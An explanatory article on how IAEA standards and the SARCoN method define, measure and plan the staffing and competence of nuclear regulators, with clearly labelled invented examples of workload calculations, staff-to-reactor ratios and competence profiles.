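# How the IAEA assesses the competence and staffing of nuclear regulators, and whether AI institutes could be reviewed in the same way

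## What international standards require of a nuclear regulator's staff

A nuclear regulator is the national authority that licenses and inspects nuclear power plants and other users of radiation, and enforces the rules on them. Some countries divide this work among several agencies, so international texts use the term "regulatory body" for whichever authority or set of authorities does it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization, began its safety standards programme in 1958. Most of the standards deal with reactors, waste, transport and radiation sources, but a small part covers how many people a regulator must employ and what they must be able to do. The IAEA also publishes a method for regulators to measure their staff's abilities, and it organises visits, known as IRRS missions, in which regulators from other countries judge a host country's system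 against the standards.

### The work the staff must be able to do

The IAEA's *Managing Regulatory Body Competence* (Safety Report 79, 2013) concentrates on staff who do five kinds of work: developing regulations and guides, authorization, review and assessment, inspection, and enforcement. For a nuclear power plant, the regulator first writes the regulations that the design must meet. A company that wants to build a plant then applies for an authorization, in this case a licence, and submits an analysis meant to show that the plant will be safe. Specialists at the regulator check that analysis (review and assessment) and decide what conditions the licence should carry. Inspectors visit during construction and operation to check that the company is following the regulations and the terms of its licence. If it isn't, the regulator takes enforcement action, which under Article 7 of the *Convention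 on Nuclear Safety*, a treaty on nuclear power plants, can be as severe as suspending, modifying or revoking the licence.

The licence holder keeps the prime responsibility for safety, so the regulator's staff need not be able to run a reactor, but they must be able to tell whether the people who run it have made a sound case. Similarly, they need not be able to do the work of the outside experts whom many regulators consult, but they must know enough to specify the advice the regulator buys and to judge what it receives. Safety Report 79 calls a regulator with this knowledge an "intelligent customer".

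### A ladder of texts

The IAEA has written about regulators' staff at several levels. The text becomes more detailed with each step down, and its authority becomes weaker.

The Fundamental Safety Principles are the top level of the IAEA's safety standards. Under Principle 2, a regulator should have "adequate legal authority, technical and managerial competence, and human and financial resources" for its responsibilities. The second level is the Safety Requirements, which include *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016), known as GSR Part 1 (Rev. 1). Its Requirement 18 is the central requirement on staff. The third level is the Safety Guides, which recommend how to meet the requirements. The relevant guide is *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (2018), or GSG-12.

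These three levels make up the safety standards. Supporting publications sit below them and include Safety Report 79 and two technical documents on SARCoN, the Systematic Assessment of Regulatory Competence Needs, which is the IAEA's method for comparing the competence a regulator requires with the competence it has. The IAEA's *Methodology for the Systematic Assessment of the Regulatory Competence Needs (SARCoN)* (2015) covers regulators of nuclear installations. A second IAEA document (2019), with the same main title, covers regulators of radiation facilities and activities, such as hospitals and industrial users of radioactive sources.

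The verb in an IAEA sentence shows how binding it is. Requirements use "shall" and guides use "should", and a regulator that departs from a "should" is expected to take another measure that protects people equally well. Safety Report 79 describes good practice in the plain present tense, which the IAEA explains is expert opinion. The only mandatory statements in the report are those it quotes from the requirements. The 2015 SARCoN document has even lower standing. The IAEA notes at the front that its editors have not edited the document and that the views are those of the contributors.

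Even a mandatory requirement, written with "shall", does not by itself bind a national regulator. GSG-12 explains in its opening pages that, under the IAEA's statute, the standards bind the agency in its own operations and bind states in operations that the agency assists. Otherwise, regulating safety is a national responsibility, and the standards have the force of national law only where a state has adopted them in its own regulations, as many have.

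The standards are worded generally partly because of how the IAEA makes them. Its secretariat and consultants draft a text, committees of experts nominated by member states review it, the member states comment, and the Commission on Safety Standards, whose members include senior government officials, endorses the result. The wording has to suit countries with dozens of reactors as well as those whose only radiation sources are in hospitals.

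### Requirement 18, phrase by phrase

Under Requirement 18, a regulator must employ "a sufficient number of qualified and competent staff" to carry out its functions and responsibilities. The staff must be "commensurate with the nature and the number of facilities and activities to be regulated".

The IAEA requires each regulator to work out how many staff it needs and to be able to show its reasoning. It sets no figure or ratio of staff to reactors. Paragraph 4.11, under Requirement 18, calls for a human resources plan that gives "the number of staff necessary and the essential knowledge, skills and abilities" for all the regulatory functions. An outside reviewer who asks whether a regulator has enough people will ask for this plan first, and a regulator without one falls short of the requirement however many staff it has.

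*Qualified* and *competent* ordinarily mean different things. A qualification is a degree, certificate or record of experience that a person brings to the post. Competence is the combination of knowledge, skills and attitudes that a person needs to perform a particular task. A metallurgist with a doctorate is qualified, but she may not be able to inspect welds at a working plant, write up a deficiency so that it survives a legal challenge, or hold her position in a meeting with the operator. For this reason, Safety Report 79 sorts competences into four groups, only one of which is technical knowledge.

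The staff must be *commensurate* with the number and nature of the facilities the regulator oversees. The number determines how much licensing and inspection there is to do, and the nature determines which specialists the regulator needs and how deep their knowledge must go. A country with several hundred X-ray machines and no reactor needs many routine inspections but no reactor physicist. A country that has just ordered its first power plant needs reactor specialists before there is any plant to inspect. No one can therefore judge a regulator's staff from the headcount alone, or by comparison with a neighbouring country's. A sufficient staff can also become insufficient without anyone leaving, if the government approves a new kind of facility.

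The last phrase, "to perform its functions and to discharge its responsibilities", means that the regulator must have enough people, with enough ability, for the five kinds of work described above and for anything else national law assigns to it.

Paragraph 4.13 also requires the regulator to have a process to develop and maintain the skills of its staff, including a training programme based on "an analysis of the necessary competence and skills". The programme must cover the regulator's own procedures for authorization, inspection and enforcement, as well as principles and technology. The IAEA does not specify in the requirement how to carry out the analysis. It offers SARCoN as an optional method, and a regulator that did an equally thorough analysis another way would also comply.

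### The treaty obligation

One text on regulators' staff, the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), does bind states. Its Article 8 obliges each party to establish or designate a regulatory body with "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources to fulfil its assigned responsibilities". This resembles Principle 2 because the treaty also draws on the IAEA's work. Its obligations are based largely on a 1993 IAEA publication, *The Safety of Nuclear Installations*, according to an IAEA booklet on the Convention (2024). Article 8 also requires an effective separation between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

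The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* is narrower than the IAEA standards. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land, and Article 2 defines a regulatory body as one with the authority to license and regulate these installations from siting to decommissioning. A regulator that supervises only hospitals and industrial sources is subject to Requirement 18 but not to Article 8.

The treaty also does not say how much competence is "adequate". Each party reports on how it has carried out its obligations, and the other parties review the report and question that party at periodic meetings. The pressure on a government with a weak regulator comes from having to explain itself to other governments. In practice, much of the meaning of "adequate" comes from the IAEA's standards, which are not binding. The IAEA describes them as a consistent and reliable means for parties to fulfil their obligations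 under the safety conventions, and it wrote the 2015 SARCoN document partly to help states carry out Article 8. A government can decline to follow Requirement 18, but it would then need another way to explain at a review meeting why its regulator's resources are adequate.

### Staffing and competence

Article 8 lists competence and human resources separately, and the IAEA also treats them separately. Staffing is the number of people a regulator has for its workload. In Safety Report 79, the IAEA calls staffing and competence "interrelated", but a regulator can be short of one and not the other.

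Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation is an example of a regulator with too few people. Power Technology, a trade publication, reported that a follow-up IRRS mission had raised the regulator's lack of recruitment of expert staff as a concern. Failing to hire experts also leaves gaps in competence, but the remedy here was recruitment, because training existing inspectors would not have increased their number.

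A regulator in a country that is starting a nuclear programme could have the opposite shortage, with enough staff but too little expertise. Safety Report 79 distinguishes new recruits, who have basic knowledge, from developing staff, who have working knowledge, and from established staff, experts and managers, who have advanced knowledge. If a young regulator filled every post in its plan with new recruits, it would have nobody able to challenge a reactor vendor's safety analysis.

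The two problems have common causes. In 2013 the IAEA listed retirements, difficulty in recruiting replacements, fewer university places in nuclear subjects and competition from other employers. Countries new to nuclear power were adding to demand for the same small pool of experienced regulatory staff. In these conditions, a regulator that loses a senior specialist can often fill the post only with someone less able.

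### Why competent staff are not enough

The IAEA states in its 2015 SARCoN document that having enough staff who can all do their jobs is "necessary, but not sufficient" for the regulator itself to be competent.

An inspector who finds a cracked pipe and correctly judges it dangerous can make people safer only if the law allows the regulator to order a shutdown. The regulator must also have the money to send her to the plant and a reliable procedure for getting her report to someone with the power to decide. That person must not answer to a ministry whose main interest is keeping the plant running. These conditions, which do not depend on the inspector's knowledge or skill, correspond to the other items in the texts: legal authority, financial and managerial resources, and the separation of the regulator from those who promote nuclear energy.

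For the same reason, Safety Report 79 treats managing competence as part of a regulator's overall management system, with its own budget, and not as a task for the training department alone. If an assessment finds that nobody at the regulator understands a safety-critical technology, the regulator has a serious problem whatever its legal powers. But the regulator may still be ineffective even if the assessment finds no gaps, so its legal framework, funding and independence need to be examined separately.

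### How the guidance developed

The IAEA's guidance on competence began as guidance on training. In 2001 the agency published a technical document, TECDOC-1254, which used the functions of a nuclear regulator to work out what competences its staff would need. It followed the "systematic approach to training", in which an organization identifies its training needs, then designs, delivers and evaluates courses to meet them. The first SARCoN guidelines added a way to find gaps between the competences staff had and those they needed.

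In 2009 the IAEA set up a steering committee to advise it on helping states manage their regulators' competence. The committee wanted something broader than a training framework, which led to Safety Report 79. The report replaced TECDOC-1254 in 2013, extended the approach from nuclear facilities to all radiation facilities and activities, and treated recruitment, reorganization and outside support, as well as training, as ways to acquire competence. The evidence the IAEA cites for it is modest: the committee's work, contributions from senior experts, and a 2010 study based on 20 regulators' answers to a questionnaire about best practice in training. A survey of what respected regulators do cannot show whether regulators who follow those practices catch more safety problems than those who do not.

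The SARCoN document for nuclear installations followed in 2015, GSG-12 in 2018 and the SARCoN document for radiation facilities in 2019. The steering committee is now called the Steering Committee on Regulatory Capacity Building, and the IAEA (2025) announced its 17th meeting. The programme for the IAEA's April 2026 conference in Vienna, *Effective Nuclear and Radiation Regulatory Systems*, included a talk on using SARCoN.

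None of the main standards was under formal revision in early 2026. The 10 March 2026 copy of the IAEA's list of standards in preparation has no entry for the Fundamental Safety Principles, GSR Part 1 or GSG-12. The most closely related entry is a guide on leadership, management and culture for safety, which had reached the publication stage. Safety Report 79 and the SARCoN documents are not standards, so they would not appear on the list.

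However, a review of the upper levels may be coming. In a long-term plan approved in May 2025, the IAEA (2025) kept the three-level structure but called for a review of the Safety Fundamentals and a check on whether the current Safety Requirements need revising. Rostechnadzor, the Russian nuclear regulator, reported that the Commission on Safety Standards had since agreed to review the standards every five years. The current GSR Part 1 and GSG-12 are both more than five years old. Under the long-term plan, a decision to revise them would depend on what a review finds and how much the change would matter for safety, not on age alone. In the plan, the IAEA also expects the overarching requirements, including Requirement 18, to stay largely stable.

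## Working out how many staff a regulator needs

Requirement 18 sets no number, so each regulator has to work out its own and justify it in its human resources plan. The IAEA's GSG-12 recommends that senior managers review the functions the regulator must perform, break them down into tasks, estimate the workload, and then work out the number and mix of staff needed. They should repeat this regularly because people leave and the facilities change.

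### From functions to workload

GSG-12 lists more functions than the five kinds of work on which Safety Report 79 concentrates. Its core functions also include emergency preparedness and communication with the public and other interested parties. Its supporting functions include legal advice, research, finance, record keeping and recruitment. A plan that covers only inspectors and reviewers will therefore underestimate how many staff the regulator needs.

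Emergencies are hard to staff for because they rarely happen. The IAEA suggests giving emergency roles to people in ordinary posts and, if necessary, diverting them from routine work during an emergency. The staffing plan then needs hours for exercises and preparation but no standing emergency team, and the regulator accepts that a real emergency will delay inspections and reviews.

The human resources plan must also include a strategy to make up for the loss of qualified staff. An average turnover rate is a poor basis for this strategy, because a regulator whose senior specialists are all in their late fifties can have low turnover today and lose most of its experience within a few years. The IAEA's *Nuclear Power Human Resources Modelling Tool* (2021), the manual for a workforce simulation, separates departures into job changes, dismissals, retirements and moves out of the nuclear industry.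 It applies a different rate to each age group, since younger people mostly change jobs and older people retire. Daniel Palma of the Brazilian National Nuclear Energy Commission told an IAEA gathering that the loss of skills and knowledge since 2015 had been "brutal, especially in the regulatory body".

The last step is to consider how the facilities will change. New and ageing reactors both add work, and a reactor that closes still needs oversight during decommissioning and waste disposal.

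### An invented example

GSG-12 leaves the regulator to calculate how many staff it needs. One simple method is to count hours of work, as in the following example. The figures are all invented and much smaller than those of a real regulator of power reactors.

| Work | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Inspection | 7,200 |
| Licence reviews | 8,000 |
| Drafting regulations and guides | 3,000 |
| Emergency duties | 1,800 |
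| Total | 20,000 |

An employee who works 220 eight-hour days a year is present for 1,760 hours. If training, meetings and administration take a quarter of that time, 1,320 productive hours remain. Dividing 20,000 hours of work by 1,320 gives 15.2, so the regulator needs 16 qualified staff.

Sixteen staff are enough only if nobody leaves. With 8% turnover, the regulator loses about 1.3 people a year. A recruit takes two years to qualify, so the regulator needs about 2.6 people in training at any time. Rounded up, that is 3 trainees, which brings the total to 19 staff.

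Now suppose the government approves two more reactors. Overseeing their construction adds 6,000 hours of work a year, which raises the total to 26,000 hours and the number of qualified staff needed to 20. At the same turnover, the regulator needs 3.2 trainees to replace those who leave, which rounds up to 4.

The four additional specialists have to be qualified when construction starts, so the regulator must hire them two years earlier, on top of the three trainees it already has. If it waits until construction starts, its 16 qualified staff can supply only 21,120 of the 26,000 hours needed each year, and the shortfall of nearly 4,900 hours will last until the new recruits qualify. Hiring early can look like overstaffing to a finance ministry, because for two years the regulator pays 23 people, seven of them in training, to do work that 16 can manage.

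The calculation also leaves out the time qualified staff spend training new staff. In GSG-12, the IAEA recommends giving new staff only limited tasks, under supervision, until they have completed an initial period of training. If each trainee took up 150 hours of a qualified colleague's time in a year, 7 trainees would use 1,050 hours. That is almost all of the 1,120 spare hours the regulator gained by rounding up from 15.2 people to 16.

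The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each person had 1,200 productive hours instead of 1,320, the original workload would need 17 qualified staff. If turnover were 15%, the regulator would need 5 trainees instead of 3. A regulator that records how its staff spend their time can check such assumptions against experience, which makes its plan easier to defend.

### Paying for the plan

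A regulator needs funding before its workload grows. The IAEA recommends in GSG-12 that the regulator's funding be reviewed periodically, with attention to coming changes in the type and number of facilities. A large change in a national nuclear power programme should be expected to change the regulator's needs significantly.

The IAEA's safety guide *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme* (SSG-16, 2020) covers the funding of new regulators. A government can pay for oversight entirely from the state budget or recover at least part of the cost from operators, either by having the regulator charge them directly or by collecting the money itself and passing it on. In either case, the IAEA recommends that legislation guarantee adequate funding and that the funding be flexible enough to follow the workload. A fixed annual grant would not be flexible enough in the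 invented example, because the regulator has to grow by about a fifth before any new reactor is under construction.

### In-house and outside expertise

Counting hours measures the amount of work but not the range of specialists needed to do it. In the example, licence reviews take 8,000 hours, or about six people's time. The IAEA's SSG-16 lists 18 fields in which a country with nuclear power needs training, from reactor physics and materials science to earth sciences and human behaviour. Six reviewers cannot be expert in all of them. A small regulator must either employ more specialists than its workload justifies or get some expertise from outside.

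Many regulators get expert analysis from an outside body called a technical support organization. Others use universities, government laboratories, consultants or the regulators of other countries. In a 2011 guide to workforce planning, the IAEA describes the trade-off for a country as a whole. If every organization employs all the experts it needs, each is more self-sufficient, but the country needs more experts in total. A shared group needs fewer people and can more easily keep specialists whose skills any one organization needs only occasionally.

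The IAEA allows a good deal of outsourcing. GSG-12 accepts even the permanent outsourcing of work that is complex, specialized or infrequent. But it sets limits, three of which bear directly on staff numbers:

- The regulator should not delegate its responsibility for core functions. A laboratory may calculate whether a reactor's emergency cooling is adequate, but the regulator must decide whether to grant the licence.
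- The regulator should have adequate competence of its own in every core and supporting function.
- It should have enough staff to operate the regulatory system without depending on the immediate availability of outside experts.

The second limit makes a regulator an "intelligent customer". In the case of the cooling calculation, someone at the regulator has to notice that the reactor vendor's analysis rests on a doubtful assumption and recognise that settling the matter needs an independent calculation the regulator cannot do itself. That person then has to specify the work, follow it without steering the result, and judge whether the answer is sound.

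A regulator most needs its own specialists when outside experts disagree. In SSG-16, the IAEA warns against over-reliance on outside advice, particularly where experts reach conflicting conclusions about very unlikely events that would have severe consequences. It recommends that the regulator make a conservative decision in these cases. A regulator with no specialist in the field might not notice the conflict, especially if it has asked only one expert.

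Outsourcing also saves fewer staff than it first appears to. Suppose the invented regulator, with its original 20,000 hours of work, contracts out 5,000 hours of licence review. The remaining 15,000 hours need 12 people, but if specifying, supervising and checking the contracted work takes 1,250 hours, the regulator needs 13. Its staff must include people who understand each field in which it buys advice.

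In a small country, the regulator and the operator may also need the same experts. The IAEA recommends that outside advice to the regulator be independent of any support given to the operator. If a country has only one group of specialists in reactor cooling, and the operator already employs them, the regulator may have to look abroad. Working with foreign experts may require translation, which GSG-12 warns can cause misunderstandings in a highly specialized field.

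### Is there a standard number of staff per reactor?

GSG-12 says the size of a regulator depends on the types and numbers of facilities, the regulatory approach, the legal arrangements, and how far the regulator uses outside experts. Neither its staffing chapter nor Requirement 18 gives a ratio of staff to reactors. SSG-16 tells governments to identify the approximate number of experts they need but does not suggest a figure.

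The IAEA's modelling tool comes closer to giving a figure, because it simulates the workforce a country needs for a nuclear power programme, including the regulator's staff. However, its data on regulators come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and users cannot change them. A country planning a single reactor under a very different legal system would therefore get a projection based on American practice. This may be useful as a first guess, but it is not an international standard.

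An explicit estimate comes from outside the IAEA. IRDP's *Staffing, Training, and Technical Support*, a guide for countries setting up a nuclear regulator, estimates that a regulator needs about 40 staff to license its first reactor and about 30 more when licensing of the second begins. Even under this simple rule the ratio of staff to reactors is not constant, since it falls to about 35 per reactor with the second. The estimate also assumes outside help, as IRDP suggests that the regulator could rely on a technical support organization when work is heavy, such as during the review of a licence application.

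Ratios can mislead, but people are tempted to use them because they are easy to calculate from two published numbers. To see how they mislead, suppose the invented regulator oversees two operating reactors and some hospitals and industrial sites that use radiation. Each row in the table below changes one thing about the original regulator and leaves the two operating reactors unchanged. The staff counts exclude trainees.

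| Change | Hours a year | Qualified staff | Staff per operating reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 16 | 8 |
| Contracts out 5,000 hours of review, and spends 1,250 hours managing the contracts | 16,250 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Another agency takes over hospitals and industrial sites (2,600 hours) | 17,400 | 14 | 7 |
| Staff make their own safety calculations (4,000 hours) | 24,000 | 19 | 9.5 |
| Two more reactors are under construction (6,000 hours) | 26,000 | 20 | 10 |

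The ratio ranges from 6.5 to 10. If the last row also counted the reactors under construction, its ratio would fall to 5. The second regulator has only moved some of its experts to another organization, but someone comparing the five as if they were different countries might conclude that it was badly understaffed. A fair comparison of two real regulators would have to add the support organization's staff, exclude work unrelated to reactors, and allow for construction and decommissioning. The number of reactor designs also matters, because a regulator can reuse much of its analysis for units of the same design but has to start again for each different one.

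The regulatory approach is the hardest factor to adjust for. A prescriptive regulator writes detailed technical rules and checks that operators follow them, whereas a goal-setting regulator sets safety targets and leaves operators to show how they will meet them. In its 2011 guide, the IAEA says that more prescriptive regulation is likely to require more resources at the regulator, while putting the burden of proof on the operator may mean the operator needs more staff.

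SSG-16 notes that writing and updating detailed rules takes a lot of the regulator's resources, but that checking an operator's own safety case can be difficult unless the regulator's staff are highly competent. A goal-setting regulator might therefore need fewer people, but more senior ones, who are harder to find and cost more. Regulators also differ in how deeply they look, with some mainly auditing the operator's management system and others repeating the safety calculations themselves. Two regulators with the same reactors can therefore reasonably arrive at quite different staff numbers.

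### Hiring for a first reactor

A country building its first nuclear power plant may have no nuclear regulator, or only one that deals with hospitals and industry, so it cannot start from its current staff and adjust. SSG-16 divides the preparation into three phases. The first ends when the government is ready to decide whether to have nuclear power, the second when the country is ready to invite bids for a plant or negotiate a contract, and the third when the plant is ready to operate. IAEA training slides give about 3 to 7 years for the second phase and 7 to 10 for the third.

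In Phase 1 the government hires few or no regulators. It identifies the regulator's future senior managers, who start to learn about nuclear regulation. It also estimates what kinds of experts the country will need and roughly how many, and looks for gaps in the country's universities and training centres. The IAEA suggests sending trainees abroad early, with arrangements to bring them back and pay and careers good enough to keep them.

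At the start of Phase 2 the government fills the senior posts. The new managers should consider their regulatory approach before they recruit anyone else, since it affects how many people they need and what those people must be able to do. The regulator then needs staff who can write safety requirements for the bidding and later review the site and the construction licence application. It recruits gradually through the phase and works out which staff it will need in Phase 3, particularly inspectors.

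During Phase 3 the regulator keeps hiring and training people to oversee construction, the manufacture of components and, towards the end, the commissioning of the plant. If it waited until construction began to look for inspectors, it would have the same shortfall as the invented regulator, but no experienced staff to cover the gap.

This schedule can be tight. IRDP recommends hiring five or more people a year, depending on how early the regulator starts. At exactly five a year, and if nobody leaves, the regulator would take eight years to reach the 40 staff that IRDP considers necessary to license a first reactor. If Phase 2 lasts seven years, it would end the phase with 35 people. If Phase 2 lasts three years, it would end with 15, and would have to hire about 13 a year instead of five to reach 40 by then. Many of those 40 would still be in training when the licence application arrived.

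A new regulator can reduce its early workload by adopting another country's regulations. In the past, many countries importing their first plant used those of the vendor's country, where the regulator had already licensed a similar design. This saves much of the drafting, but the IAEA points out that the importing country then has to keep up with every change in the other country's rules, and may have to reconcile two systems if it buys its next reactor from a different supplier. Consultants can also fill gaps, but SSG-16 treats them as a short-term measure and recommends that the regulator develop more permanent expertise of its own.

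A hiring plan only works if there are people to hire, and a regulator on civil service pay may lose candidates to the operator and its contractors. The IAEA therefore makes the supply of experts a task for the government as well as the regulator. At a meeting in Vienna some years ago, regulators from 27 countries noted that a few countries had a strategy for supplying regulatory staff and that many others had only begun working on one, as World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA says national strategies needed for regulatory competence*.

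## Writing competence profiles with the SARCoN method

A staffing plan sets out how many people a regulator needs and in which fields, but not what each of them must be able to do. SARCoN adds this through three processes. In Process 1, managers write competence profiles, which list the levels of competence that a task, position or unit requires. In Process 2, they measure the staff against these profiles, and in Process 3 they repeat the exercise from time to time. A regulator can also use the profiles to recruit staff and to specify the expertise it wants from a technical support organization.

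### Four quadrants and 18 areas

Managers in different units need a common list of competences, or they will describe similar work in different terms. The IAEA provides one in Safety Report 79. Its four-quadrant model divides regulatory competence into four groups and 18 areas. The sample items below paraphrase the questionnaire in the 2015 SARCoN document.

| Quadrant | Competence areas | Sample item |
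|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal, regulatory and organizational basis | Legal basis (1.1), policies and approaches (1.2), regulations and guides (1.3), management system (1.4) | Understanding the powers of the regulator and its staff |
| 2. Technical disciplines | Basic (2.1), applied (2.2) and specialized (2.3) science and technology | Understanding control systems, including the reliability of their software |
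| 3. Regulatory practices | Review and assessment (3.1), authorization (3.2), inspection (3.3), enforcement (3.4), developing regulations and guides (3.5) | Recognising when a breach of a licence needs immediate action |
| 4. Personal and behavioural competences | Problem solving and analytical thinking (4.1), personal effectiveness (4.2), communication (4.3), teamwork (4.4), management and leadership (4.5), safety culture (4.6) | Staying committed to a team's objectives after the team has rejected one's own ideas |

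The IAEA's *Quadrant Model* web page describes the model as an aid to discussing and analysing competence needs. The model applies to groups as well as individuals, and each regulator has to adapt the detailed items to its own circumstances.

The questionnaire has 220 items, of which only 46 are technical. Most items begin with "comprehension", "ability" or "appreciation", which correspond roughly to knowledge, skills and attitudes. For example, an inspector should understand methods for finding the root cause of an event, be able to write an inspection plan, and appreciate which inspection methods are most efficient. Attitudes are the hardest to deal with. The IAEA notes that direct teaching is not enough to develop them, because they depend partly on the organization's culture.

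Quadrant 3 has an area for each of the five kinds of work that Safety Report 79 concentrates on, but none for emergency preparedness, which is also a core function. The IAEA explains in its 2019 document that other competences cover emergencies implicitly. The relevant items in the 2015 questionnaire are scattered among policies (1.2), regulations (1.3) and inspection (3.3), so a regulator worried about its readiness for an accident would have to collect them itself.

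### What Basic, Medium and High mean

The IAEA defines three levels of competence in general terms. Basic is general competence in an area, medium is enough for routine cases, and high is for more sophisticated cases or for work at the strategic level of the regulator. Managers enter "not applicable" (NA) in a profile if a task or position does not need the area. "None" is for the later self-assessment, because staff, especially new recruits, may not yet have any competence in some areas.

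These definitions are too general to apply consistently, so the 2015 document also has a specific set for each area. The table below summarises the sets for five areas.

| Area | Basic | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Legal basis | Has a basic understanding of the relevant legislation | Understands thoroughly how the law relates to his or her duties | Can take complex legal considerations into account when doing or supervising the work |
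| 2.3 Specialized science and technology | Is a graduate in a related field, without training or practice in the speciality | Has an advanced degree in a related field, or is an experienced practitioner with some nuclear experience | Is a recognised expert, at least within the regulator |
| 3.3 Inspection | Can gather information and assist experienced inspectors | Has practical experience of inspecting against set criteria | Can develop inspection programmes, supervise inspections and check that licensees correct violations |
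| 3.4 Enforcement | Knows the enforcement policy and can assist experienced inspectors | Can identify violations and tell minor from major ones | Can handle unusual cases and evaluate the remedies a licensee proposes |
| 4.3 Communication | Communicates mainly with colleagues and supervisors | Communicates clearly with licensees and in public meetings | Communicates clearly on technical and policy matters with leaders of industry and government |

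A "High" therefore means something different in each quadrant. In quadrants 1 and 3 it depends mostly on how difficult a case the person can handle, and for communication it depends on the audience. In quadrant 2 the levels depend on education and experience, and Basic is roughly a university graduate who has not yet practised. These technical levels are easy to check from a CV, although a CV is evidence of qualification rather than competence.

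The High level in specialized science also depends partly on the regulator. It requires comprehensive knowledge and a reputation as an expert, but that reputation need not extend beyond the organization. The only fire specialist at a small regulator could earn it more easily than one of ten fire specialists at a large regulator, so two regulators that both report a High level may not have equally good experts.

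The IAEA strongly recommends that regulators adapt the definitions and allows them to use more than three levels. They may need to adapt the definitions for area 1.3, on regulations and guides. Medium in this area includes the ability to draft new regulations, so an inspector who knew the existing ones thoroughly but could not draft one would rate only Basic. A regulator could rate area 1.3 on knowledge alone and assess drafting under area 3.5, which has almost the same definitions. Senior managers should agree on all the definitions before anyone starts rating.

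The required level does not have to rise with seniority. The people who carry out technical work often need the deepest technical knowledge, while their managers need an overall understanding. For example, a head of unit may need only a Medium level in specialized science when some of her staff need High.

### From functions to tasks

Process 1 has three steps. In step 1, managers list the regulator's units and the functions of each, using national law and the IAEA standards. They should include units that do not exist yet if the regulator expects to need them. For example, the regulator in a country about to order a reactor might list a unit for inspecting construction.

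In step 2 they break the functions down into tasks. A task is a measurable piece of work that a manager can assign, often with a deadline, and the time it takes is a guide to its size. For each task they record which unit leads and which units support it. In an example from the IAEA's 2019 document, a medical inspection unit leads inspections of medical users of radiation, with support from a licensing unit. A regulator that has already documented its functions and tasks in its management system can go straight to step 3.

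A regulator that has not done so can start from the sample tasks in Safety Report 79. The IAEA divides inspection into 12 tasks, including interviewing people at the facility, taking measurements and writing the report, and lists the main competence areas for each. The lists do not include competence levels, and regulators should not copy them without thought. For example, the IAEA lists no technical area for judging whether a facility is safe and complies with the rules, although an inspector could hardly judge this without technical knowledge.

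### From tasks to a position

In step 3, managers decide what level of competence each task needs in each area, group the tasks into positions, and assign the positions to individuals or units. The IAEA suggests that a team do the rating because it takes a long time. A training coordinator, either a staff member or an outside consultant, plans the work and explains the questionnaire to participants.

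A position is a generic post that several people may hold. In each area, it needs the highest level that any of its tasks needs. For example, if four tasks need High, Medium, Medium and Basic in an area, the position needs High.

Suppose an inspector at a regulator of nuclear power plants leads routine inspections, reviews a proposed change to a plant's control system, and drafts enforcement letters. The levels below are invented and cover five of the 18 areas.

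| Area | Routine inspection | Control-system review | Enforcement letter | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Legal basis | B | B | H | **H** |
| 2.3 Specialized science and technology | M | H | B | **H** |
| 3.3 Inspection | H | M | B | **H** |
| 3.4 Enforcement | B | NA | M | **M** |
| 4.3 Communication | M | B | M | **M** |

Leading inspections requires a High level in area 3.3 because the inspector supervises others. The control-system review requires High in area 2.3 because she must be able to find faults in the new software that the operator and its supplier may have missed. The letter requires High in area 1.1 because the operator may challenge it in court, but only Basic technical knowledge. This is consistent with Safety Report 79, where the IAEA lists no technical areas for its sample enforcement tasks but says in a footnote that enforcement staff should have a baseline of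 technical skills.

The rule doesn't depend on how often a task comes up. If the inspector spent 90% of her time on routine inspections, an average weighted by time would set the legal competence required in her profile close to Basic. Someone with only that level would not be able to write a sound enforcement letter on the rare occasions when the regulator needed one. Under the highest-level rule, someone who meets the profile can do every task in the post.

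### When nobody can meet the profile

However, the rule can also produce a profile that no candidate meets. Each of the inspector's tasks needs High in only one area, so the regulator could split them among three people with one High each. One person doing all of them would have to be able to lead inspections, have a reputation as an expert in control systems, and be able to handle complex legal questions. Few people meet all three requirements.

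A profile with high levels in several areas can be realistic. The IAEA's 2019 document includes an example profile for a senior medical inspector that also has three high levels, in specialized science, inspection and communication. An inspector could plausibly develop all three in one career. The invented post is harder to fill because its tasks belong to different professions.

The regulator can make the post easier to fill by moving tasks out of it:

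| Area | All three tasks | Without the letters | Routine inspection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Legal basis | H | B | B |
| 2.3 Specialized science and technology | H | H | M |
| 3.3 Inspection | H | H | H |
| 3.4 Enforcement | M | B | B |
| 4.3 Communication | M | M | M |

If a lawyer writes the letters, the post no longer needs High in legal basis, and if a specialist does the reviews, it no longer needs High in specialized science. A large regulator can do this easily, because one lawyer can write letters for many inspectors and one specialist can review control systems at every plant. A small regulator may not have enough of either kind of work to justify another post.

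It could instead divide the task itself, with the inspector setting out what she found and which licence condition the operator broke, and a lawyer shared with another agency writing the rest. The inspector's part of the letter might then require only Medium competence in legal basis.

The regulator could also pay an outside body to review the control system. The inspector would then need a lower level of competence, but the IAEA considers it important for the regulator to keep at least one senior expert in the subject on its own staff.

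A manager who cannot fill a post may want to lower the required levels to match the available candidates. This is justified only if the tasks have changed too. Otherwise the inspector still has to write letters that need a High level of competence in legal basis, but the regulator will find no gap when it later compares its staff with the profile.

### How much detail to go into

Before it starts, a regulator has to choose between rating the 18 areas and rating every item in the questionnaire. It also has to decide whether to rate tasks first or go directly to positions. Suppose it has 60 tasks and 8 positions. The number of ratings would be:

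| | 18 areas | 220 items |
|---|---|---|
| Rating each task | 1,080 | 13,200 |
| Rating each position directly | 144 | 1,760 |

Many of these ratings would be "not applicable" and take only a moment, but applying the full questionnaire to every task would still be a large job for a regulator of this size.

Rating only the 18 areas saves most of this work, but it can misrepresent the technical side of a post. Area 2.3 has 24 items, from fire analysis to the decommissioning of nuclear installations. The inspector in the invented example needs High in only one of them, the item on control systems and software. If the whole area is rated High, a recruiter might look for someone with a much broader background than the post needs, or hire a recognised expert in the wrong speciality. If another task in the post also needed High in earthquake analysis, the area would still have a single High rating,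 and the profile would not show the need for a second speciality. A regulator could reasonably use the 18 areas for most of the profile and the individual items for quadrant 2. SARCoN does not describe this combination, but the IAEA encourages regulators to tailor the method.

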